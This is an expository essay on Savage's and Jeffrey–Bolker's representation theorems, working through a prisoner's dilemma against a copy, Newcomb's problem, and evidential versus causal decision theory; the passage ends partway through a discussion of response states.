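# Savage's and Jeffrey–Bolker's representation theorems for agents whose copies act as they do

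## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy, and what a representation theorem does

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on what she should choose. A representation theorem in this field is a proof that if an agent's ranking of her options obeys certain axioms, some assignment of probabilities and utilities reproduces that ranking. One such axiom is transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. The assignment reproduces her ranking in the sense that she prefers one option to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

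Two of these theorems treat the agent's own acts differently. The statistician Leonard Savage, in The Foundations of Statistics (1954), kept acts separate from states of the world. He defined a state as a full description of what the agent does not control, and gave probabilities only to states and sets of states. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in The Logic of Decision (1965), treated an act as a proposition that has a probability like any other, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem on which Jeffrey's theory rests. For many decisions it makes no difference which framework one uses, but it matters when the agent's choice is evidence about something she cannot influence. A game against a copy of herself is one of the clearest cases.

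### The example and its two verdicts

An agent and her copy sit in separate rooms and cannot signal to each other. Each either cooperates or defects. The table gives the agent's payments, and the copy's mirror them.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $3 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $5 | $1 |

The agent cares only about her own dollars, so sympathy for the copy cannot explain anything she does. Each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her. Conditional on either act, she gives probability 0.9 to the copy's doing the same. Before she decides, she thinks herself as likely to cooperate as to defect. She therefore gives probability 0.45 to joint cooperation, 0.45 to joint defection and 0.05 to each of the two mismatches, and her overall probability that the copy cooperates is 0.5.

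Defecting pays more whatever the copy does. It brings $5 instead of $3 if the copy cooperates, and $1 instead of $0 if the copy defects. This argument for defecting uses statewise dominance, the rule that an agent should prefer an act that is better in every state.

An equally short argument supports cooperating. If the agent learned that she was about to cooperate, she would think it 90% likely that the copy would too, and her expected payment would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0, or $2.70. If she learned that she was about to defect, her expected payment would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or $1.40. Learning that she was about to cooperate would therefore be much better news.

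The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of dominance reasoning going badly wrong. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he does not study. He ignores the effect of studying on whether he passes. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are independent of the acts, but "independent" has more than one sense. The copy's act is causally independent of the agent's, since nothing she does influences it, but it is not probabilistically independent, since her act changes how probable it is. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses this distinction to separate the two main rules of choice, and remarks that defenders of each rule accuse the other side of making something like the student's mistake.

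Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, calculated using the probability of each state conditional on the act. Under causal decision theory, she should choose the act with the highest expected utility when the probabilities reflect only what the act would influence. The evidential value of an act A is the sum, over the states S, of P(S given A) × u(A and S). If the act influences none of the states, its causal value is the same sum with P(S) in place of P(S given A).

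The evidential values are the $2.70 and $1.40 above. For the causal values, the agent uses 0.5 as the probability that the copy cooperates, whichever act she is considering, and gets $1.50 for cooperating and $3.00 for defecting. With any probability q for the copy's cooperation, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting 1 + 4q, so defecting always leads by 1 + q. With these payoffs, the evidential rule favours cooperation only when the probability of a match exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. With the prison terms in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, and a partner whom the prisoner thinks 80% likely to choose as he does, the expected sentence is 2.4 years for staying silent and 4 years for confessing, so the evidential rule again favours the cooperative act.

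### Lewis's identification with Newcomb's problem

The same split between rules appeared earlier in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A chooser may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor has forecast that she will take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Taking both boxes dominates because it yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, but taking only the opaque box is better news because it indicates that the million is probably there.

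David Lewis (1979) argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are the same. He first gives the prisoners Newcomb's payoffs. Each may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other does not take his thousand. As in Newcomb's problem, neither prisoner can affect whether he receives the million. The only remaining difference is that the million depends on a prediction in Newcomb's problem and on the other prisoner in the dilemma.

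Lewis removes that difference in steps. The prediction can be made at any time, as long as the choice has no effect on it. No one even has to make a prediction, as long as some process takes place whose outcome could warrant one. The best such process is to put a replica of the chooser in a replica of his predicament and see what it does. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, namely the fellow prisoner. Lewis therefore describes the dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

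He did not think the replica had to be a good one. With his payoffs, the two rules give different recommendations when the average estimated reliability of the replica exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the value of the thousand to the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, that threshold is 0.5005, barely better than chance. The formula is for payoffs like his, where taking the thousand gains the same amount whatever the other prisoner does. In the running example, defecting gains $2 against a cooperator and $1 against a defector, so the formula doesn't apply, and the threshold is 5/7. A match probability of 0.9 exceeds both thresholds.

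Critics have since argued that the two puzzles don't always coincide, because the two choosers may know different things. The running example avoids part of this worry because the agent is stipulated to have a definite opinion about how well the copy matches her.

Lewis would defect, but in a later paper, *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, he conceded that he could not persuade his opponents. They point out that people who take one box get millions and people who take both get thousands. Similarly, those who cooperate with copies average $2.70 and those who defect average $1.40. Lewis answers that the riches were reserved for the irrational, and that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. He concluded that one-boxers may consistently reject this answer, and called the result a standoff. If he is right that it is a standoff, a general account of preference should be able to describe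 people on both sides.

### How tightly the two acts are tied

With a match probability of 0.9, the agent's act is imperfect evidence of the copy's act but doesn't cause it, and either one could still cooperate while the other defects. Some defenders of evidential decision theory doubt that the act would still be evidence after careful deliberation. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the argument, which he attributes chiefly to Ellery Eells. The argument is that a rational agent's choice results from her beliefs, desires and deliberation. If she is fully aware of these, she can already infer from them anything about the copy that she could have learned from her choice. Her choice then adds no evidence, so the probability that the copy cooperates is the same whether she cooperates or defects, and evidential decision theory recommends defection after all.

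Armendt replies with a variant of the dilemma from Bas van Fraassen. Each prisoner may slip, choosing one act and performing the other, and the prisoners' slips tend to occur together. Since slips do not come from beliefs and desires, no amount of knowledge about those beliefs and desires removes the correlation. This seems to show that evidential ties between acts can persist, though perhaps not that they are common. In any case, the 0.9 in the running example is the agent's probability at the moment of choice, after she has taken account of everything she knows about herself.

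If the 0.9 is raised to 1, the agent is certain that she and the copy will act alike. Their acts are then perfectly correlated but still distinct, performed by two bodies in two rooms. "The agent defects and the copy cooperates" is a consistent description of a world, though she gives it probability zero. Cooperating is now worth $3 as news and defecting $1. Lewis would still defect, however certain the prisoners were of deciding alike, even though the agent seems simply to be choosing between those two sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the same position on a predictor who is certain to be right, because a chooser who took one box would still have done better by taking both.

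Leslie (1991) draws the opposite conclusion. He imagines a double in the other half of a universe who throws a stone if Leslie does, and who "could not fail to, granted that he really was my double". He calls this relation quasi-causing, which he says is not true causation but is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. He thinks Lewis failed to accept the force of his own points. But the guarantee holds only if the figure in the other half of the universe is a true double, and that is a question of fact.

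The tie between the acts is logical when the agent and the copy run the same computation on the same input. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls two propositions logically independent if all four combinations of their truth and falsity are logically possible. Given the description of this case, only two are possible. The $5 and $0 outcomes would require the same computation to return different results for the same input. If either machine might misfire after computing, the acts can differ and the tie is imperfect, much as in van Fraassen's variant.

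Under a logical tie, the acts have news values of $3 and $1, just as they do under perfect correlation, so the evidential rule treats the two cases alike. The dominance argument is harder to apply, because it holds the copy's act fixed while the agent's act varies. An agent who is merely certain of a match can make sense of that supposition, even though she is sure that no mismatch will happen. Under a logical tie, the supposition contradicts the description of the case. A causal decision theorist may answer, correctly, that no signal passes between the machines, but she still has to explain what it would mean for one of them to act differently while the other did not. Logical decision theory, a recent family of rules, addresses such dilemmas, in which the world contains agents who resemble the chooser or predict her reasoning. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic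 Philosophers* describes it as a claimed improvement on the causal rule.

### From preferences to probabilities

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, state the typical theorem as a conditional. If an agent's preferences obey certain constraints, then there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function apart from the choice of zero and unit, whose expected utilities rank the options as she does. The proof constructs her probabilities from her preferences, so she does not have to report how confident she is of anything.

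Suppose we already know that the agent's utility equals her dollars, and we offer her a ticket that pays $1 if the copy cooperates. If she ranks the ticket equal to 50 cents for certain, her probability that the copy cooperates is 0.5. A full representation theorem has to derive her utilities from the same ranking too, so it needs a great many options and some demanding axioms.

An agent who believed that her opponent was tossing a fair coin would also price the ticket at 50 cents, so the 0.5 doesn't capture the copy's resemblance to her. To capture that, her preferences must also fix how probable the copy's cooperation is given her own, or the resemblance must enter the description of her problem in some other way.

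A framework describes an agent's beliefs and preferences, but even a complete set of probabilities and utilities doesn't determine which act she should choose without a decision rule. Frameworks and rules are easy to confuse because each framework is usually paired with a particular rule. Savage's is paired with the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility over the states, and what that rule recommends depends on what counts as a state. Jeffrey's is paired with evidential decision theory, but his formula applies just as well to things that nobody is choosing. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* uses it to work out whether a fan should be glad to hear that an injured player will be on the field tonight. An agent can rank propositions as good or bad news in this way without accepting that she should perform whichever act would be the best news.

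The defector is such an agent. She would welcome the news that she will cooperate, but given the choice, she defects. Armendt calls the two rankings preferences-for-news and preferences-for-action, and thinks that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory succeeds with the first. Her preferences-for-action are a problem for the theory. Meacham and Weisberg take preferences to encode dispositions to behave, and on that reading a theorem has to represent her preferences-for-action.

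Almost anyone can be represented easily if the representation may get her beliefs wrong. Meacham and Weisberg observe that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that this does not make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, after a blow to the head, acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences. The theorem still assigns him the probabilities and utilities he had before the blow, though they no longer describe his mind. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise objects that nothing in these theorems indicates that the probabilities they construct from preferences are the agent's degrees of belief.

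The dilemma against a copy is easy to misdescribe in this way. One could describe a defector who is 90% sure of a match as following the evidential rule with a match probability of 0.5, since cooperating would then be worth $1.50 and defecting $3.00. That description fits her choice but misstates her opinion of the copy. For the cooperator, even a false probability doesn't work if the states are the copy's two acts and their probabilities stay the same whatever she does. If q is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 1 + 4q, which is higher for every q. One would have to change the states or change her utilities, and changing her utilities would contradict the stipulation that she cares only about her own dollars.

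So the test for each theorem is whether it can describe both the cooperator and the defector, with utilities in dollars and with each agent's real beliefs about the copy. The two agents share beliefs and desires but rank the two acts in opposite orders. Any formula that computes a ranking from probabilities and utilities alone, and treats both agents the same way, must give them the same ranking. A theorem can fit them both only if it can represent a further difference between them, whether in what each counts as a state, in how each revises her probabilities when she supposes that she acts, or in whether the ranking is of choices or of news.

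## How Savage's theorem works and where it assumes independence

Savage built his theorem from states, consequences, acts and a ranking of the acts. A consequence is anything the agent wants to bring about or avoid. An act is a function that assigns one consequence to every state. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl gives him a six-egg omelet in the state where the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs in the state where it is rotten. Throwing it away gives him a five-egg omelet in both states, but wastes a good egg in the first. Savage identified each act with its list of consequences, so two ways of acting that lead to the same consequence in every state count as one act.

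The ranking covers far more than the acts the agent could perform, because it takes in every function from states to consequences. Savage proved that if the ranking obeys seven postulates, a probability measure P over events and a utility function u over consequences represent it. For an act f with possible consequences x1 to xn, the expected utility is

P(f yields x1) × u(x1) + … + P(f yields xn) × u(xn).

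### The seven postulates

Let f ≽ g mean that the agent likes act f at least as much as act g, and f ≻ g that she strictly prefers f. A consequence x can also stand for the constant act that yields x in every state. Her ranking of f and g given an event E is her ranking of the two acts after both are changed outside E to have the same consequences there. An event is null if she is indifferent between all acts given that event. The table closely follows the compact list of postulates in Gaifman and Liu (2017), *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*.

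| Postulate | In plain words | Formal content |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | She can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive. | f ≽ g or g ≽ f; if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h |
| P2, the sure-thing principle | Where two acts have the same consequences, those consequences make no difference to how she ranks the acts. | Suppose f and g agree outside E, and so do f′ and g′. If f = f′ and g = g′ on E, then f ≽ g exactly when f′ ≽ g′ |
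| P3 | She ranks consequences in the same order whatever event occurs. | If E is not null, x ≽ y given E exactly when x ≽ y |
| P4 | Which event she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. | If x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then (x on E, y elsewhere) ≽ (x on F, y elsewhere) exactly when the same holds with x′ and y′ |
| P5 | She is not indifferent between all consequences. | x ≻ y for some x and y |
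| P6 | A small enough event cannot overturn a strict preference, whatever happens in it. | If f ≻ g, then for any x there is a finite partition of the states such that, for each cell A, (x on A, f elsewhere) ≻ g and f ≻ (x on A, g elsewhere) |
| P7 | If she likes an act at least as much as each consequence of a second act, she likes it at least as much as the second act. | If f ≽ g(s) given E for every s in E, then f ≽ g given E; likewise with the preferences reversed |

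P2 makes preference given an event E well defined by ensuring that it does not depend on which consequences the acts share outside E. P6 excludes any consequence so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it would decide every choice.

Not all of these are plausible as demands of rationality. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, accepts only transitivity and P2 as unambiguous candidates for principles of rational preference. He reports that Patrick Suppes classed P5 and P6 as structural, meaning that the proof needs them but rationality doesn't require them. James Joyce added two more structural assumptions: that the agent can compare any two acts, and that her ranking covers every function from states to consequences.

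Hartmann (2020) proved in *Savage's P3 is Redundant* that P3 follows from Savage's other postulates. In an erratum correcting the paper's statement of P5 and P6, Frahm and Hartmann (2023) point out that the proof uses neither, so P1, P2, P4 and P7 are enough. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023) showed that none of the remaining six postulates follows from the rest. P3 is still useful because it shows where dominance comes from.

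### From bets to probabilities

Savage first derives the agent's beliefs from her bets. By definition, she considers E more likely than F if she would rather bet on E than on F for the same prize. P4 guarantees that this preference doesn't depend on which prize is offered.

This ordering of events behaves as one would expect of likelihood. For example, no event is less likely than the impossible one, and adding the same event to both sides of a comparison makes no difference. To see why the second property holds, let C be an event that overlaps neither A nor B. Bets on A and on B both lose if C occurs. Changing both so that they win in C turns them into bets on "A or C" and on "B or C". Both bets change in the same way, so by P2 the agent must rank them as before.

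An ordering can satisfy all these conditions and still match no probability measure. Gaifman and Liu cite a counterexample that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg published in 1959, which orders the events built from five states. P6 excludes such cases by ensuring that the agent can divide the states as finely as she likes.

Coin tosses show how fine divisions yield numerical probabilities. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails. Suppose the agent thinks they are all equally likely, and is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if the copy cooperates and one that pays $1 if any of 512 chosen sequences comes up. Her probability that the copy cooperates is then 0.5. If she valued the first ticket more than a ticket on 700 sequences but less than one on 701, her probability would lie between 700/1,024 and 701/1,024. With twenty tosses, the two bounds would be less than a millionth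 apart.

Savage couldn't assume a fair coin, since a coin's fairness is defined by probability, so he constructed nearly uniform partitions, in which any r + 1 cells together are at least as likely as any r cells. He first split an event into two roughly equal parts and a remainder, where adding the remainder to either part would make it at least as likely as the other. He then moved pieces of the remainder into the two parts, cutting what was left by at least half at each step. Repeating this on the parts gives nearly uniform partitions with as many cells as one wants, and these determine a single probability measure.

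The construction requires infinitely many states, so an agent who distinguished only "the copy cooperates" from "the copy defects" would violate P6. To apply the theorem to her, we have to divide those two possibilities further, for instance by the results of a long series of coin tosses.

### Utilities, and what is unique

Once the agent has probabilities, an act with finitely many consequences amounts to a lottery over them. Savage could then use the method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed for lotteries with known probabilities. To fix the scale, let $0 have utility 0 and $5 have utility 1. If the agent is indifferent between $3 for certain and a bet that pays $5 if an event E occurs and $0 otherwise, then the utility of $3 is the probability of E. For the agent in the dilemma, that probability is 0.6. By the same method, $1 has utility 0.2, and multiplying every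 utility by 5 restores the scale on which a dollar is worth one unit of utility. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

The preferences therefore determine the utilities, apart from the choice of unit and zero point, and the probabilities completely. The probabilities are determined only if each consequence has the same utility in every state. Suppose an agent thinks the copy 50% likely to cooperate and values a dollar equally in both cases. She ranks bets the same way as someone who thinks the copy 80% likely to cooperate but values a dollar four times as much if the copy defects. Savage's theorem gives the first description because it assigns utilities to consequences alone.

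The postulates do not rule out the second description. As Bradley points out, P3 ensures only that the agent orders consequences the same way in every event, and his defence of P4 already assumes that the strength of her preferences doesn't vary either. This doesn't matter in the running example, because each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her whatever the copy does. In other problems, it is another way that a representation can fit someone's choices but misstate her beliefs.

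### How the postulates yield dominance

Statewise dominance isn't one of Savage's postulates, but it follows from P2, P3 and transitivity. The two acts in the dilemma show how. If the states are "the copy cooperates" and "the copy defects", in that order, then cooperating is the pair ($3, $0) and defecting is the pair ($5, $1).

The intermediate pair ($5, $0) differs from cooperating only in the state where the copy cooperates, so by P2 the agent can disregard the other state. By P3 she prefers $5 to $3 in this state, as she does in general, so she prefers ($5, $0) to cooperating. Defecting differs from ($5, $0) only in the state where the copy defects, where defecting pays $1 instead of nothing, so by the same reasoning she prefers defecting to ($5, $0). By transitivity, she prefers defecting to cooperating.

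The same method works for any two acts with finitely many consequences. One starts with the worse act and replaces its consequences with those of the better act, one event at a time. The agent likes each new act at least as much as the one before it, and strictly more if the event is non-null.

Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, note that Savage first used that name for an informal idea of dominance, which he used to motivate both P2 and P3. They prove that each postulate is equivalent to its own dominance condition, and that both strengthen a single, more basic one.

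The derivation uses no probabilities, so it holds however likely the agent thinks the copy is to cooperate. If the states are the copy's two acts, an agent who cooperates must therefore violate at least one postulate.

### Independence without a postulate

Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are independent of the acts, but none of Savage's seven postulates requires this independence. They constrain only the ranking of functions. Bradley lists both causal and probabilistic independence among the conditions that Savage places on states, but these are conditions on how one sets up a decision problem before applying the theorem.

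Savage could not have added evidential independence to the list without changing the framework. Evidential independence requires that the probability of each event E, given that the agent performs f, equal the probability of E. But an event is a set of states, and states describe only what she does not control, so no event corresponds to her performing f. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* likewise observes that Savage's agent never assigns a probability to the proposition "I choose this act". The postulates do not include causal independence either, since they contain no term for what an act influences.

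Savage's theorem assumes independence in its definition of an act and in its formula for expected utility. The formula uses the same probability function P for every act, just as the causal calculation for the dilemma used a probability of 0.5 for both cooperating and defecting.

This leaves out the effect an act can have on the probability of a state. Bradley notes that people who have insured their homes against fire may take less care, so buying a policy can make a fire more probable. Suppose a company offers two policies with the same price and payout, but installs free smoke alarms with one of them. A fire is less likely under that policy. But if the states are "fire" and "no fire", and the customer cares only about money, the two policies have the same consequence in each state. They are therefore the same function from states to consequences, and Savage's framework counts them as one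 act, even though the customer can tell them apart.

Bradley uses the same observation to explain why the sure-thing principle looks compelling. In general, it matters both what an act's consequences are and how probable the act makes them. Savage's definition removes the second consideration, so only the consequences are left to compare. Using bets to measure belief relies on a similar assumption. Fire insurance, for example, is a bet on a fire. If buying it changes the chance of a fire, the price someone would pay for it no longer measures how likely she thought a fire was beforehand.

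The usual remedy is to describe the states more finely. With health insurance, one would replace "good health" and "poor health" with combinations of the genetic, environmental and historical factors that determine how a person's health responds to being insured. Bradley thinks this can be very difficult. Savage knew that people rarely describe their decisions in full detail, and allowed coarser descriptions for what he called small-world problems. But the coarse states still have to be probabilistically independent of the acts, and whoever draws up the table of states has to check this herself.

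She also has to decide which kind of independence to check for. The theorem is the same whether we read P as the agent's opinion about things she does not influence or as an opinion that learning of her act would not change. The agent does not influence her copy's act, but learning of her own act would change her opinion about what the copy does. P1 to P7 do not determine whether the copy's act may serve as a state.

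### Acts that nobody could perform

The derivation of dominance used the pair ($5, $0), although neither of the agent's acts in the dilemma has those consequences. Savage could use it because his ranking covers every function from states to consequences. Bradley states this requirement as an additional postulate, P0, and calls it the rectangular field assumption, a name he takes from John Broome. With two states and four possible payments, there are 4 × 4 = 16 such functions, and the agent can perform only two of them. *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (Herrmann 2023) gives a slightly larger example, in which 10 states and 10 consequences produce 10¹⁰, or ten billion, acts to rank.

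Constant acts are among them. For the cook, there has to be an act that produces a six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu allow that he could imagine such a miracle, but they object that he must also take it seriously enough to rank it alongside things that could really happen. Money is less troublesome, because someone could pay the agent $3 whatever the copy does. But they argue that if we have to replace every consequence with a sum of money before applying the theory, it loses its main attraction, which is that it can evaluate things other than money.

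P3 makes the problem worse. Suppose someone prefers £100 to a case of wine, but would prefer the wine if inflation were high. Bradley uses this case to show that P3 fails unless we describe consequences in more detail, for example by replacing "£100" with "£100 when inflation is low". But the rectangular field assumption then requires an act that yields "£100 when inflation is low" in states where inflation is high. Consequences have to be specific enough that their value doesn't depend on the state, but general enough to occur in any state, and few descriptions meet both requirements.

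The economist Robert Aumann raised an objection of this kind in a 1971 letter to Savage. Savage replied that a consequence is ultimately something the agent experiences, and that impossible acts "serve something like construction lines in geometry". He argued that someone can say whether an act would be attractive even if it isn't available. Bradley finds neither answer convincing. He says he would generally rather be amused than sad, but not if a close friend had just died, so even the value of an experience depends on the state of the world.

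Jeffrey's objection concerns the agent's beliefs. One of the functions she has to rank yields nuclear war if it rains tomorrow and peace if it doesn't. In a passage that Herrmann quotes, Jeffrey wrote that to believe such an act was open to her, she would have to revise her view of what causes war and weather so radically as "to make nonsense of whatever judgment" she might offer. This is a problem because Savage derives her beliefs from her preferences among such acts. If considering an act changes her beliefs about rain or war, her preference reflects the changed beliefs instead of the original ones, which the theorem was supposed to recover.

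A defender of Savage could ask the agent to rank the act while holding her actual beliefs fixed. She would treat the act purely as a list of consequences, without asking how anyone could bring them about. That may be what Savage meant by construction lines. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because drawing a construction line doesn't change the figure, but it is not obvious which of her beliefs could stay the same if the weather determined whether there was war or peace.

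The pair ($5, $0) has the same problem if we treat it as a way of playing the game. The agent would have to defect when the copy cooperates and cooperate when the copy defects, so she would never match the copy, even though she is 90% confident that she will. The pair is unobjectionable as a side bet with a third party, because she can accept a bet on the copy's act without changing how she plays.

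### Gaifman and Liu's version without constant acts

Savage's theorem doesn't need all of these impossible acts. In *Context-Dependent Utilities* (2015), and more fully in a 2017 paper, Gaifman and Liu proved a version that needs only two constant acts, one of which the agent prefers to the other. Two are enough to determine the probabilities, since a bet needs only a prize and something worse.

For utilities, Gaifman and Liu never move a consequence into a state where it could not occur. Suppose that the cook thinks the egg 80% likely to be good, and that the two constant acts pay $0, with utility 0, and $10, with utility 1. He compares two prospects:

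- a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and $0 otherwise;
- $10 if the egg is good and certain coin tosses come out in a certain way, and $0 otherwise.

If he is indifferent when the event that pays $10 has probability 0.6, the omelet's utility is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. He never has to imagine a good omelet made with a rotten egg.

However, Gaifman and Liu's result covers only acts with finitely many consequences. Savage had considered this restriction and rejected it. He granted that it might seem to be almost no restriction in practice, since one could round the length of a human life to the nearest microsecond and still have a finite number of possibilities, but he objected that the same reasoning would banish infinite sets from applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that his system was meant to provide a philosophical foundation for subjective probability, and that handling choices among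 finitely many options with finitely many consequences is enough for this purpose. That seems right for the dilemma against a copy, which has two options and four payments.

Their version also removes part of the basis for Jeffrey's objection. If an agent has no power over war and peace, and the states already describe whether war will break out, the theorem no longer requires an act that brings war on every rainy day. But one can still cut and paste acts, meaning that for any two acts and any event, there is a third act that matches the first if the event occurs and the second if it doesn't. So one can construct ($5, $0) from cooperating and defecting, by taking the consequence of defecting where the copy cooperates and that of cooperating where the copy defects. Since someone could pay each of these sums in either state, the derivation of dominance still works.

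In Savage's theorem, acts are functions from states to consequences, and every act's expected utility is calculated with the same probability measure. So if the states are the copy's two possible acts, the calculation does not include the agent's 90% confidence that the copy's act will match its own.

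## Treating the copy's act as a state in Savage's framework

The copy's act looks like a natural choice of state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes states as things outside the agent's control that influence the outcome of her decision, and the copy's act fits that description.

Suppose the states are "the copy cooperates" and "the copy defects", each subdivided by coin tosses so that P6 can hold. The derivation that replaces the payments for cooperating one at a time then shows that Savage's postulates require the agent to prefer defecting, whatever probability she gives to the copy's cooperating. This holds even if she is certain what the copy will do. If she is sure that it will defect, raising $3 to $5 makes no difference to her, but raising $0 to $1 still does. If she is sure that it will cooperate, only raising $3 to $5 matters.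 The two states cannot both be null, because she would then be indifferent between all acts, which P5 forbids.

Dominance is harder to justify when acts have infinitely many consequences. A 2026 forum post, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, reports a proof that, with countably many states, P1 to P7 contradict a strict dominance rule covering all acts. The dilemma avoids this problem because each act has only two payments, so the derivation needs only two replacements.

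The cooperator therefore has no representation over these states, because her values require a different set of probabilities for each act and Savage's formula allows only one set. The formula gives cooperating its value of $2.70 only if the copy cooperates with probability 0.9, and gives defecting its value of $1.40 only if the copy cooperates with probability 0.1. More generally, according to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), if the acts do not influence the states, Jeffrey's value for an act equals the Savage expected utility that the act would have once the agent had conditioned on performing it.

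The cooperator may accept both P2 and P3. Suppose a third party offers her a choice between two tickets. One pays $5 if the copy cooperates and $1 if it defects, and the other pays $3 and $0. Her choice of ticket neither affects the game nor tells her anything about how the copy will play, so she takes the first, which pays more either way. But the first ticket is the same function as defecting, and the second is the same function as cooperating. She prefers ($5, $1) to ($3, $0) when they are tickets and has the opposite preference when they are ways of playing. Savage's ranking contains each function only once, so it cannot record both preferences.

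*States and Eventualities* argues that a state in axiomatic decision theory is an "eventuality", which the theory implicitly assumes to be independent of the process by which someone observes the agent's preferences. The copy's act meets this requirement when the agent is choosing between tickets, but not when she is choosing between cooperating and defecting, because observing that preference requires letting her play, and how she plays is evidence about what the copy does.

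### Two acts with identical payments

The problem remains even when neither act dominates the other. Suppose both acts pay $3 if the copy cooperates and $0 if it defects, and the match probability is still 0.9. Both acts are then the function ($3, $0), so Savage counts them as one act. The cooperator values cooperating at 0.9 × $3 = $2.70 and defecting at 0.1 × $3 = $0.30. Savage's framework cannot represent her preference for cooperating, because she would have to prefer an act to itself.

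Weakening the postulates would not help her, because P2 and P3 restrict how an agent ranks different functions, and here there is only one. The defector, by contrast, is indifferent between the acts, as the framework requires, because each is worth $1.50 on the causal rule.

Savage's framework also merged the two insurance policies. The smoke alarms changed the chance of a fire, so both evidential and causal theorists would want to distinguish those policies, whereas only evidential theorists see a difference worth representing in the copy's case.

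She would even pay any fee below $2.40 to cooperate. With a $1 fee, for example, cooperating yields $2 or −$1, less than defecting in each state, but its evidential value is still $1.70, against $0.30 for defecting. Lewis found a standoff over whether such a fee is worth paying, and the choice of framework does not resolve it.

### "The copy matches me" as a state

The cooperator can avoid both problems by taking the states to be "the copy matches me" and "the copy differs from me". This rearranges the original dilemma's payments into a different table.

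| | Copy matches the agent | Copy differs from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $3 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1 | $5 |

Neither act dominates. If m is the probability of a match, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth m + 5(1 − m), or 5 − 4m. Cooperating is worth more exactly when m exceeds 5/7, which is also the evidential rule's threshold. With m at 0.9, the values are again $2.70 and $1.40. In the example with identical payments, the acts become ($3, $0) and ($0, $3), two different functions worth $2.70 and $0.30.

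The agreement with the evidential rule arises because she thinks a match is 90% likely whether she cooperates or defects, so her act is no evidence about whether the copy will match it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* proves the general result. If the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and each act together with each state settles everything the agent cares about, then weighting outcomes by the unconditional probabilities of the states gives the act's value in Jeffrey's sense.

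But matching is not causally independent of her act. If the copy is going to cooperate, the agent brings about a match by cooperating and a mismatch by defecting. A causal theorist will say that she has repeated the mistake of the student who treated passing the exam as a state, because her act affects which state obtains.

That influence also makes bets a poor measure of her belief, because a ticket on a match can change how she plays. A defector who thinks the copy is 60% likely to cooperate will switch to cooperating if she is given a ticket that pays $10 for a match. By the causal rule, cooperating is then worth 0.6 × 13, or $7.80, and defecting is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 11, or $7.40. A ticket on the copy's act gives her no reason to switch, because it pays the same however she plays.

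The match states also misdescribe the defector. She is as confident of a match as the cooperator is, but her choice fits Savage's formula only if m, the probability of a match, is lowered to 5/7 or less, which misstates her opinion of the copy. Each pair of states therefore describes only one of the two agents correctly.

### Response states

Matching was evidentially independent of the agent's act only because the correlation was symmetrical. Suppose instead that she thinks the copy is 90% likely to cooperate if she cooperates and 30% likely to cooperate if she defects. The probability of a match is then 0.9 if she cooperates and 0.7 if she defects, so even an evidential theorist cannot treat matching as a state. According to *Decision Theory*, Jeffrey replaced Savage's formula partly because an agent might be unable to find states independent of her acts.

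A general way to construct states is to let each one specify what results from every act. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, calls the set of these states the canonical state space. For example, if someone can own a firm or not, and can end up with $100 or $0, there are four states: one where both acts yield $100, one where neither does, and two where only one does. Schipper takes the construction from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1976) and reports that it has been attributed to Jeffrey. Edi Karni also advocates it in *States of Nature and the Nature of States* (2016).

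Applied to the copy, the recipe produces four response states, each of which says what the copy does for each of the agent's acts.

| | Copy always cooperates | Copy does what the agent does | Copy does the opposite | Copy always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $3 | $3 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $5 | $1 | $5 | $1 |

Defecting is better in three of these states, but not in the one where the copy matches whichever act the agent chooses, so dominance doesn't apply. The agent's opinions about the copy constrain the probabilities in two ways. If she cooperates, the copy cooperates in the first two states, so their probabilities must add up to 0.9. If she defects, it cooperates in the first and third, whose probabilities must add up to 0.3.

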